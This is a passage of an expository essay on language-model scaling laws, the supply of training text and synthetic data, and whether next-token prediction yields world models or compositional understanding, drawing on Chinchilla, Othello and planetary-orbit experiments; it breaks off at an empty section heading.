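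Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use more computing power did not hold up. For ten times the computing power, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Part of the disagreement arose because Kaplan and colleagues had used the same timetable for shrinking the weight adjustments in every run, which made short runs look worse than they could have been.

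Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then tested their conclusion on a large scale. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same computing power to train a new model, Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion weights but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight became a rule of thumb. Developers often exceed it because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ratio is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget.

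### The formula and its floor

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula that covers both model size and data:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss that a network of limited size would have even after perfect training. The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The published constants are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

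$E$ is the floor on the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that remains however good the predictor is. Suppose that four continuations are equally likely after "she opened the box and found a". Then no predictor can have an average loss below ln 4, or about 1.39. $E$ is the average of this uncertainty over all the text.

A predictor at the floor would do better than people, because it would use everything that the earlier text reveals about the next token. In a table of square roots, for example, it would have to predict the next root to the last digit. People cannot do this, so a model's distance from the floor does not measure its distance from a human mind.

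The floor is also an estimate, which researchers infer from where the fitted curve seems to be heading, because nobody has trained a model that reached it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula and put the floor at 1.82. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), which used part of the same data, got 1.89 to 1.91.

### How much data a lower loss takes

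Halving the data term $B/D^{\beta}$ requires $2^{1/\beta}$ times as much data. With Hoffmann and colleagues' $\beta$ of 0.28, that is about 12 times as much text. Halving the term again would require about 140 times the original amount.

Besiroglu and colleagues got a more favourable $\beta$ of 0.366 from 240 of the original results, which they recovered by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published graph. They found that the first fit was off because the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original paper had also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted results from a different collection of web text and assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal.

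| Fit | β | Data needed to halve the data term |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.28 | about 12 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | about 7.1 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | about 6.7 times |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.44 to 0.46 | 4.5 to 4.8 times |

These exponents are not comparable to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, although they look much better. The Kaplan curve has no floor and describes the whole loss, while $\beta$ describes only one part of the loss above the floor.

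The general shape seems fairly robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, as most fits suggest, the best ratio of tokens to weights stays nearly constant across compute budgets. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found similar exponents for diffusion models, which are trained differently from ordinary language models. But at a fixed compute budget, diffusion models did best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as ordinary models. The amount of text a learner needs therefore depends on the learner as well as the text.

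Predicting new training runs is a harder test of a scaling formula than fitting existing ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to their smaller runs and used it to predict their larger ones. The formula describes the full set of runs well, but its predictions got worse as the gap in computing power between the smaller and larger runs grew. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, likewise call scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and mention cases where simple ones break down.

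### Why a small fall in loss can matter

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the formula gives

$$\text{Gopher: }1.817+0.050+0.132\approx 2.00$$

$$\text{Chinchilla: }1.817+0.081+0.075\approx 1.97$$

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little data, which is why Chinchilla, a smaller model trained on more text, could beat it. Their total losses differ by less than 0.03, but Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

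Diminishing returns in loss do not imply a plateau in ability, because loss is averaged over all tokens and the average can hide large gains on a few of them. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a reasoning problem, and training raises the probability that a model gives to the right answer from 0.1 to 0.9. The model's loss on those tokens drops from 2.30 to 0.11, but its average loss drops by only about 0.002, even though it has gone from usually failing at such problems to usually solving them.

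The same fall of 0.002 in loss could also come from slightly better guesses about commas or footballers' surnames, with no improvement in reasoning. Loss alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers have to test the abilities themselves.

### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish two claims that people often treat as one. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on unseen data falls as a power law as computing power grows. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities appear, unpredictably, as loss falls. They argue that only the weak hypothesis is falsifiable. Loss could stop falling as computing power grows, which would refute it. The strong hypothesis does not specify which abilities will appear or when, so its supporters can answer any failure by asking for a larger model.

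This is a fair criticism of the strong hypothesis as people usually state it. But a supporter could make the hypothesis testable by stating in advance the loss at which a particular ability should appear. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin themselves want researchers to register their predictions before an experiment.

The weak hypothesis is also slightly harder to refute than they suggest. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes a floor, so it predicts that the loss will eventually almost stop falling. If a curve flattened early, a defender could claim that the floor was higher than estimated, and re-fitting has already raised the estimate by 0.12. Specific laws have proved easier to refute than the general hypothesis. Kaplan and colleagues' advice about budgets failed within two years, and researchers replaced the numbers without abandoning the general hypothesis.

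Much of the strong hypothesis's appeal comes from 2022 work by Jason Wei and colleagues. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Their examples included following a logical argument, understanding sports and recognizing figures of speech. On some tests of these abilities, models did badly up to a certain size and improved sharply beyond it.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that these jumps often look sharp because of how answers are scored. Suppose a task's answer has ten tokens, all of which must be right, and a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$. When $p$ is 0.5, only about 0.1% of its answers are completely correct. At 0.8 the figure is 11%, and at 0.95 it is 60%. The share of correct answers can therefore seem to rise suddenly even when $p$ improves steadily. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that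 jumps in the arithmetic of GPT models disappeared when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. They also produced apparent jumps in vision models by choosing a suitable score.

Their argument explains the jumps, but the jumps still matter because a task often requires a completely correct answer. A bank, for example, can't use a ten-digit total with one wrong digit. The argument does make a sudden jump in scores weaker evidence of a sudden change in how a model works. It can also help anyone testing the strong hypothesis, because a researcher who can measure $p$ in small models may be able to predict when a larger one will start getting whole answers right. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin point out that not every reported case has been explained this way.

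### How much text there is

If each further reduction in loss takes several times as much text, the supply could run short. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, compared the estimated supply of text with the growth of training datasets. They first predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In a June 2024 revision, they gave an 80% chance that language models would be using the full stock of public human-written text at some point between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028.

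The revised estimate starts from the size of Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion web pages. Each page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The estimate also assumes that only 10 to 40% of web text, after the removal of duplicates, is good enough to train on, but that developers can use it several times. These two adjustments give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be as low as 100 trillion or as high as 1,000 trillion.

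The largest training datasets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. This is consistent with Epoch AI's report that computing power for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If model size and data grow at the same rate, each grows by a factor of the square root of five, or about 2.2, a year. The web grows by perhaps 0 to 10% a year.

The first forecast failed, which is a reason to be cautious about the second. Villalobos and colleagues had assumed that about half of good training text had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, and that models could benefit from training on the same text more than once. Both findings increased the stock of usable text.

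The figures that developers disclose do not support Elon Musk's claim, quoted in OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted". DeepSeek V4, a Chinese model released in 2026, trained on 32 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology, a training-data company. That is about a tenth of the estimated stock, though closed developers may use more. OpenMined also reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the world has reached "peak data". His claim is easier to defend than Musk's if it means that demand is growing much faster than supply.

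Using the remaining public text would increase training data from 32 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, this lowers the formula's data term from 0.024 to 0.011, a drop about half the size of the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla. The calculation is rough, because the original runs used at most 500 billion tokens and the formula's predictions get less accurate further beyond that range. If it is roughly right, models have already gained most of the improvement the formula predicts from additional public text, and the open question is which abilities depend on the rest.

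### Stretching the supply

The simplest response to a shortage is to reuse text. As Villalobos and colleagues report, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that repeating text, or adding computer code, could make up for a cut of up to 75% in the amount of text. A developer with a quarter of the text could therefore train a model on it about four times with little harm. Further repetition helps less and less. At most, repetition could add the equivalent of 3 to 15 times the original data. Villalobos and colleagues assumed no more than five times, because the higher figure would require a very wasteful training procedure.

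Developers could also enlarge the model while keeping the data fixed, and in that case the formula does predict a plateau in loss. If $D$ stays at 300 trillion, the size term shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, and the loss settles just above $E$ plus 0.011. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that larger models could provide the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in computing power before the gains levelled off.

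Other sources of text look less promising. Social media and private messages might add a couple of quadrillion tokens, but using them would seriously violate privacy and would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half. Paying ten million people to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and produce about 70 trillion words in that time.

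Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the world's online images are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and its online video to 1,350 trillion, and concluded that these would not prevent a data shortage either. They counted each second of video as 30 tokens, which may be a reasonable measure of quantity but ignores anything a model could learn from video but not from text.

Better methods may matter more than any of these. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls by about 60% a year. Some of this improvement comes from getting more out of the same data, but nobody knows how much.

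### Text written by models

Language models can also write their own training text, which researchers call synthetic data. OpenAI's models alone reportedly produced about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so models can produce enough text.

The main objection is model collapse. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each model trains on the previous model's output, the outputs become steadily more uniform and less realistic. One reason is that rare expressions gradually disappear while common ones survive. Suppose an idiom appears in one sentence out of a thousand, and a model produces 1,000 sentences for its successor to learn from. Even if the model gives the idiom exactly the right probability, there is a 37% chance that none of those sentences will contain it. In that case the successor never learns the idiom, and neither do later models in the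 chain.

The example assumes that each generation of models trains only on text from the previous one, but developers don't have to do this. If they keep the original human text in the mixture, every model can still learn the idiom. Several studies cited by Villalobos and colleagues found that mixing human and synthetic text reduces the damage.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 language models to compare different mixtures of ordinary and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary text alone. Training only on rephrased text did not produce this speedup. Mixtures that included textbooks written by a model led to some of the deterioration expected from model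 collapse. These experiments covered a single round of training on synthetic text, so they are weak evidence about the effects over many generations.

Even if collapse is avoidable, a model may not be able to learn anything new from its own writing. A model that has never read about a certain village can't discover the name of its mayor by producing more sentences. Rephrasing can still help by making the same facts easier to learn, but new information has to come from somewhere else, such as a proof checker or the result of a game. Synthetic data have worked best where this kind of check is easy to run. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from machine-made geometry problems without human examples. Genewein and colleagues think developers may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by training on data that systems generate through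 interaction. That seems plausible for mathematics and programming, but there is much less evidence for it in other fields.

### What has happened so far

No general plateau has appeared yet. The broadest measure is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests on one scale so researchers can compare models that did not all take the same tests. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an Epoch AI analysis with data to December 2025, found that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. Eight points is the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

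Scores can rise in a straight line over time even while returns diminish. Computing power for the largest known models was growing about fivefold a year for much of this period. If that growth was responsible for the gains, each step of 15 points took about five times the computing power of the one before. Progress could then slow quickly if developers could no longer afford such increases, even though the relationship between computing power and scores had not changed.

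The index also depends on the tests that go into it. Models often reach the top of leading tests within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by researchers. The index can keep rising only if people keep devising harder tests. These tests cover only skills that people can assess by marking answers to questions, which leaves out the baker's sense of dough.

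The biggest difficulty is that more text may explain rather little of the rise in the index. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model, in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5, released that summer, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was more capable. The improvement must have come largely from other changes, such as better data, better methods and more reinforcement learning.

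None of this refutes the weak scaling hypothesis. GPT-4.5 may have had exactly the loss that a scaling law predicted and still have disappointed people who wanted help with programming. But a rising index alone cannot confirm a law about data. Outside researchers cannot test such a law on the leading closed models of 2026 because developers have not published how much text and computing power went into each one.

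## Whether predicting text requires a model of the world

Scaling a language model lowers its loss. Whether it also brings understanding depends partly on whether the model has to represent the world to predict what people write about it. A world model here means an internal representation of how a situation is arranged and how it changes, which a system can use to predict cases it was not trained on.

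Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in March 2023 that predicting text well requires a model of the world. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had asked him whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever surpass people. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He agreed that such prediction is statistics, but said that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them.

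### Prediction as compression

The argument starts from the mathematical fact that every good predictor is also a good compressor. Suppose two people have the same language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits (zeros and ones) as possible. They can use short codes for tokens that are likely under the model and long codes for unlikely ones. The ideal length for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits. After "the glass fell onto the stone floor and", the token "broke" takes 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if the model gives it 0.01.

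A method called arithmetic coding gets very close to this ideal for whole texts. The sender takes the line from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so "broke" gets a stretch of length 0.5. The sender then divides that stretch in the same way for the following token. If "into" has a probability of 0.25, its stretch has a length of 0.125, and picking out a stretch of that length takes about three bits. The receiver makes the same divisions with the same model and reads off the tokens. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the approximate length for a text of $n$ tokens:

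$$-\log_2 p_1-\log_2 p_2-\dots-\log_2 p_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability the model gave the first token, $p_2$ the probability it gave the second after reading the first, and so on. The total is the usual training loss summed over the text, but with base-2 logarithms, so a loss of 1 in the earlier units is about 1.44 bits. Training a model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

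In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) used Chinchilla, a language model trained mainly on text, to compress images and speech. It compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG and FLAC, which are designed for images and sound, reached only 58.5% and 30.3%. A transformer with 3.2 million weights, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of both the image and speech data. Large-scale training on text evidently gave Chinchilla some general ability to find regularities in sequences. But a model can use the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar without representing anything about what the picture shows.

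### From compression to the world

Sutskever then argues that the regularities in text have causes. People write "broke" after a glass falls onto stone because glass is brittle and stone is hard. A compressor could store separate phrases about tumblers, windows and light bulbs, but one that represented brittleness could save bits on all of them, including in new sentences. Writers' thoughts and feelings also affect what they write, so a good enough predictor should represent those too.

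He developed the idea in a lecture that August, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. If $C$ is the length of the compressed data, a good compressor should do at least as well on two files together as on each separately:

$$C(X,Y)\le C(X)+C(Y)$$

Compressing files together saves space only if they share structure. For example, a novel and an insurance claim may both depend on the fact that brittle things break easily. The theoretical limit of compression is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. No algorithm can compute it in general, but Sutskever regards training a neural network as a practical, small-scale version of the search for that program.

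The miniature version differs from the ideal in two important ways, the first of which is computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) points out that the classical theories assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A few lines of code can generate a billion digits that look random. The shortest program for those digits is therefore tiny, but no practical learner would find it by studying them. Text could likewise have a compact explanation that training never finds.

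The second difference is that ordinary training doesn't count the length of the program. Delétang and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. But the weights take up 14 gigabytes, and with those included, the total was about 14 times the size of the original. (Counting the training program instead of the weights gives large networks better results.) Training reduces only the size of the compressed text, so a network with enough room can store a million special cases without penalty, whereas the shortest program would have to replace them with general rules.

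### How strong the pressure is

Even when a network could learn the general idea, doing so may reduce its loss only slightly. If understanding how things break saves 5 bits on one token in a thousand, the average loss falls by only 0.005 bits per token. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97 nats per token, or about 2.8 bits, so the improvement is less than 0.2%. A shortcut could also get most of the benefit. Predicting "broke" whenever "glass" and "fell" have just appeared works well for stone floors. It fails when the glass falls onto a pillow, but such sentences are rarer, so getting them right would reduce the average loss even less.

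The calculation changes if we consider total savings. Suppose a network needs a million weights to represent how things break, at 16 bits per weight. Storing them takes 16 million bits. If they save 5 bits on each relevant token, the savings match that after 3.2 million such tokens, or 3.2 billion tokens of text if one in a thousand is relevant. Large models train on thousands of times as much text, so an ideal compressor would certainly store the weights. However, ordinary training adjusts weights according to the average loss, and may first improve predictions of many more common patterns. We therefore have reason to expect larger models with more data to learn more about the world, but they may not.

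In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". His earlier argument was about a sufficiently good predictor, so this remark doesn't contradict it, but it does mean that we can't use the argument to determine what any existing model has learned.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagined two people on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, although it has never seen anything above the water. It eventually cuts in and poses as one of the islanders. Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the octopus might pass for human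 for a while, but harder questions would expose it. In one of Bender and Koller's examples, an islander is running from an angry bear and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has nothing useful to suggest.

This has held up poorly as a prediction about language models, which now give sensible answers to such questions. But they were also trained on far more than two people's messages. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) asks what the octopus could learn if it had also spent twenty years connected to the transatlantic internet cable. It would have encountered many accounts of bears, including some by people who had escaped from them.

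Bender and Koller also make the conceptual claim that even an octopus that always answered correctly would lack meaning, because its words would be connected only to other words. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) replies that representations learned separately from text, images, sound and brain signals have similar structures, and concludes that text alone can provide implicit grounding. For instance, a model that has only read about colours might still place orange between red and yellow. That would be real information about the world, but it would not connect each word to the colour it names. Bender and Koller could insist that this connection is what matters. But a model that has learned how the colours relate to each other may need only a few such connections to work out the rest, so the missing part could be quite small.

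### "Just" a next-token predictor

A simpler objection is that language models cannot think because they are "just" next-token predictors. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that a simple training goal need not produce a simple system. They argue that the objection would also make people "just next-child producers", since evolution selected them for reproductive success. They accept that our ancestors' environment may have been richer than online text, but argue that a model could still acquire useful goals by learning to predict people who have goals.

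Hussain and colleagues also ask critics to be consistent. According to the theory of predictive processing, the human brain has a fairly simple goal too, which is to reduce prediction error. Critics who think such a goal rules out cognition would have to explain why it doesn't do so in people. Hussain and colleagues add that saying models "just" predict the next token ignores the later stages of training, although in 2025 next-token prediction still used most of the data and computing power.

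Hussain and colleagues make a narrow rebuttal. They don't claim that language models think, and they don't propose a definition of cognition. They explicitly exempt Bender and Koller's argument because it identifies something that models supposedly lack, and they also exempt research on particular failures. Their comparison with evolution shows that a simple goal can lead to a complex system, but not that next-token prediction has done so. Evolution also produced much simpler organisms, such as bacteria. Researchers have to examine a given network to find out what prediction has produced in it.

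### A board inside a network

A model of a board game is easier to look for inside a network than a model of the whole world, because nobody can list everything a model of the world should contain. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, which can change many times during a game.

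In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each token stood for the square where a player had placed a disc. The network had 25 million weights, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). It learned to predict legal moves without ever receiving the rules or a picture of the board.

Li and colleagues then trained 64 probes, one for each square. A probe is a small separate model that predicts one thing from the network's internal activity, in this case whether the square was black, white or empty. The probes recovered the board with high accuracy. This alone is weak evidence, because a probe can find information that the network never uses, and a complicated probe might do much of the reconstruction itself.

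So the researchers also altered the network's internal activity to match a different board, for example one with a disc's colour flipped. The network's predictions changed to moves that fitted the altered board, even though it had received the same list of moves. This is good evidence that the network was using the representation to choose moves.

Linear probes, which can only take a weighted sum of the internal activity, had done badly in this experiment. Neel Nanda and two colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With these labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer when tested on 1,000 new games. Their success makes the original finding more convincing, because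 a linear probe is too simple to do much reconstruction itself. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that such probes succeed even on a network with one layer.

The Othello experiments refute the claim that a next-token predictor can learn only which tokens tend to appear together. They don't show that a language model represents the world as well as the Othello network represents a board. Othello has 64 squares and a few fixed rules, and every game in the training data follows them exactly.

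### Rules of thumb

A network can represent the board without applying the general rules of Othello. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers who examined an Othello network in 2024 concluded that it had learned a "bag of heuristics", and that others reached the same conclusion about arithmetic in a language model. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that works in limited circumstances. For example, a heuristic might apply only when a player has just moved to a particular corner and the next square holds an opposing disc. A network can store many such rules in different units and add up their outputs. If the rules cover almost everything in the training data, the network will predict nearly as well as one that has learned the general rules.

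Similarly, a taxi driver in a city with 100 landmarks could memorize a route for each of the 9,900 possible trips from one landmark to another. He would get passengers to their destinations as reliably as a driver who had learned the map. But if a street closed, the driver who knew the map could work out a detour, while the one who had memorized routes might be stuck. More experience of ordinary trips could make the memorized routes faster without teaching that driver the map.

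Closing a street can also test a network. Another test is to measure how much of a network's behavior simple patterns explain. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) uses regression to estimate how far a model's predictions follow the frequencies of short word sequences and similarities in meaning. In a third test, Vafa and colleagues briefly train the network on a new task and see how it generalizes. If the network relies on a world model, it should treat two inputs alike when they lead to the same situation.

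They applied this to networks trained on 20 million Othello games. For each of 100 new tasks, they gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network on 100 examples. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that used the board should give the same answer for all of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.703, while one never trained on Othello scored 0.708. Training on Othello helped some other designs, including a simple recurrent network that improved from 0.228 to 0.632.

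The networks also tended to treat different boards alike, especially if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense because the original training rewarded only correct predictions of the next move.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, since a network may use a board to choose moves but not use it for an unfamiliar task. Random labels are also an odd way to test whether a network distinguishes boards, because a learner that expected similar boards to have similar labels would do badly even if it represented the boards perfectly. But this doesn't explain why the transformer failed to benefit from training when the boards were identical.

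### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment was about planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applied to much else. The force between two bodies is proportional to their masses and falls with the square of the distance between them:

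$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and converted the positions into 20 billion tokens. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

They then trained the network to output the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they took the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each sample. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. When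 they applied the same method to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

The network was not necessarily computing the strange formulas, since symbolic regression will find some formula for almost any set of bad predictions. The test itself is also a problem, because heavy and light planets follow practically the same orbit around a much heavier sun. A planet's mass is therefore almost impossible to infer from its orbit, and without the mass nobody could calculate the full size of the force. This doesn't explain the poor results for our solar system, where the researchers had rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass made no difference. When they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose masses can be inferred from their movements, the network still did not recover Newton's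 law.

### Kepler's network and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. The network started with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and it never learned this properly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from its token representations, the $R^2$ was only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network cannot calculate the distances it needs to calculate gravity.

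More data helped with this, but not efficiently. In a simpler task with one coordinate and 7,000 intervals, Liu and colleagues found that the gains slowed markedly as they increased the data to 100 million tokens. Reducing the intervals to 128 improved the results dramatically. They then replaced the intervals with ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

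The network now predicted orbits well, but it still did not use Newton's method. When it received up to 100 earlier positions, linear probes could recover the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with an $R^2$ of about 0.9. When it received only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the $R^2$ for the force rose to about 0.999.

The reason is fairly simple. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

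$$\vec r_{\text{next}}\approx 2\vec r_{\text{now}}-\vec r_{\text{before}}+\vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration $\vec a$ due to gravity. A network given only two positions almost has to compute that acceleration, so it is less surprising than it sounds that the force appeared inside it. The researchers also knew which law they wanted and chose the limit of two positions for that reason.

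Liu and colleagues' simulations were simpler than the original ones, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. They also looked for the force only with probes, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether the network would use it in a new task. Still, their results show that a small change in inductive bias can achieve what training on 20 billion tokens had not. This is a problem for the idea that more data alone will suffice, but it isn't evidence that neural networks can't learn such laws.

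The result is also awkward for Sutskever's argument, because better prediction favoured Kepler's model over Newton's. The network that used ellipses predicted orbits more accurately than the one that used forces, because it could draw on many positions and so was less sensitive to noise. An ellipse is still much more general than a collection of rules of thumb, and it models an undisturbed orbit well, but it doesn't help predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine.

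Kepler did not discover the law of gravitation either, and Newton drew on more than orbits, connecting the Moon's motion with the fall of objects on Earth. Sutskever's point about compressing two files together suggests that a network might need similar variety, because a law of force that barely shortens a description of orbits alone could shorten a combined description of orbits, falling stones and tides much more. Neither group trained a network on such a mixture, so a network that was might still learn the force without anyone limiting it to two positions.

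## Combining known parts in new ways

Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", even on hearing it for the first time. This ability to understand or produce new combinations of known parts is called compositionality. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack this ability, and that the human mind therefore cannot be a neural network.

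### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, contrast knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. Someone with a phrase book can learn to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers are never in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity, and they think it holds for thoughts as well as sentences. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

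1. Thought is systematic. Whoever can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs.
2. The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, as the two sentences do.
3. Symbol systems build complex representations out of parts, so systematicity follows from their design.
4. Networks represent each thought by units that have no such parts, so a network could represent one of the two thoughts and be unable to represent the other.
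5. Therefore the mind is a symbol system and not a network, at the level at which it represents the world.

A language of thought is a system of mental representations with parts and a grammar. It need not resemble English or any other spoken language.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also discuss productivity, the capacity to understand an unlimited number of sentences. No one actually understands an unlimited number, but people cope with harder sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit is their memory rather than their knowledge of the language. Rumelhart and McClelland, who built the past-tense network, doubted this because people can hardly follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is easy to follow. They then set productivity aside because systematicity leads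 to the same conclusion and requires only short sentences.

The first premise is hard to deny for simple thoughts about dogs and cats. The third is weaker than it looks because, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected, symbol systems can be unsystematic too. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "dogs" only as the subject of a sentence, and the program would then handle "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Fodor and Pylyshyn demand that connectionists explain why nature produces only systematic minds, but they must also explain why nature avoids grammars like that one.

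The fourth premise drew the most replies. It applies to a network with one unit for "dogs as chasers" and another for "dogs as the chased", because such a network could have the first unit without the second. But Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had repeatedly tried to build networks with structured representations.

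### The implementation dilemma

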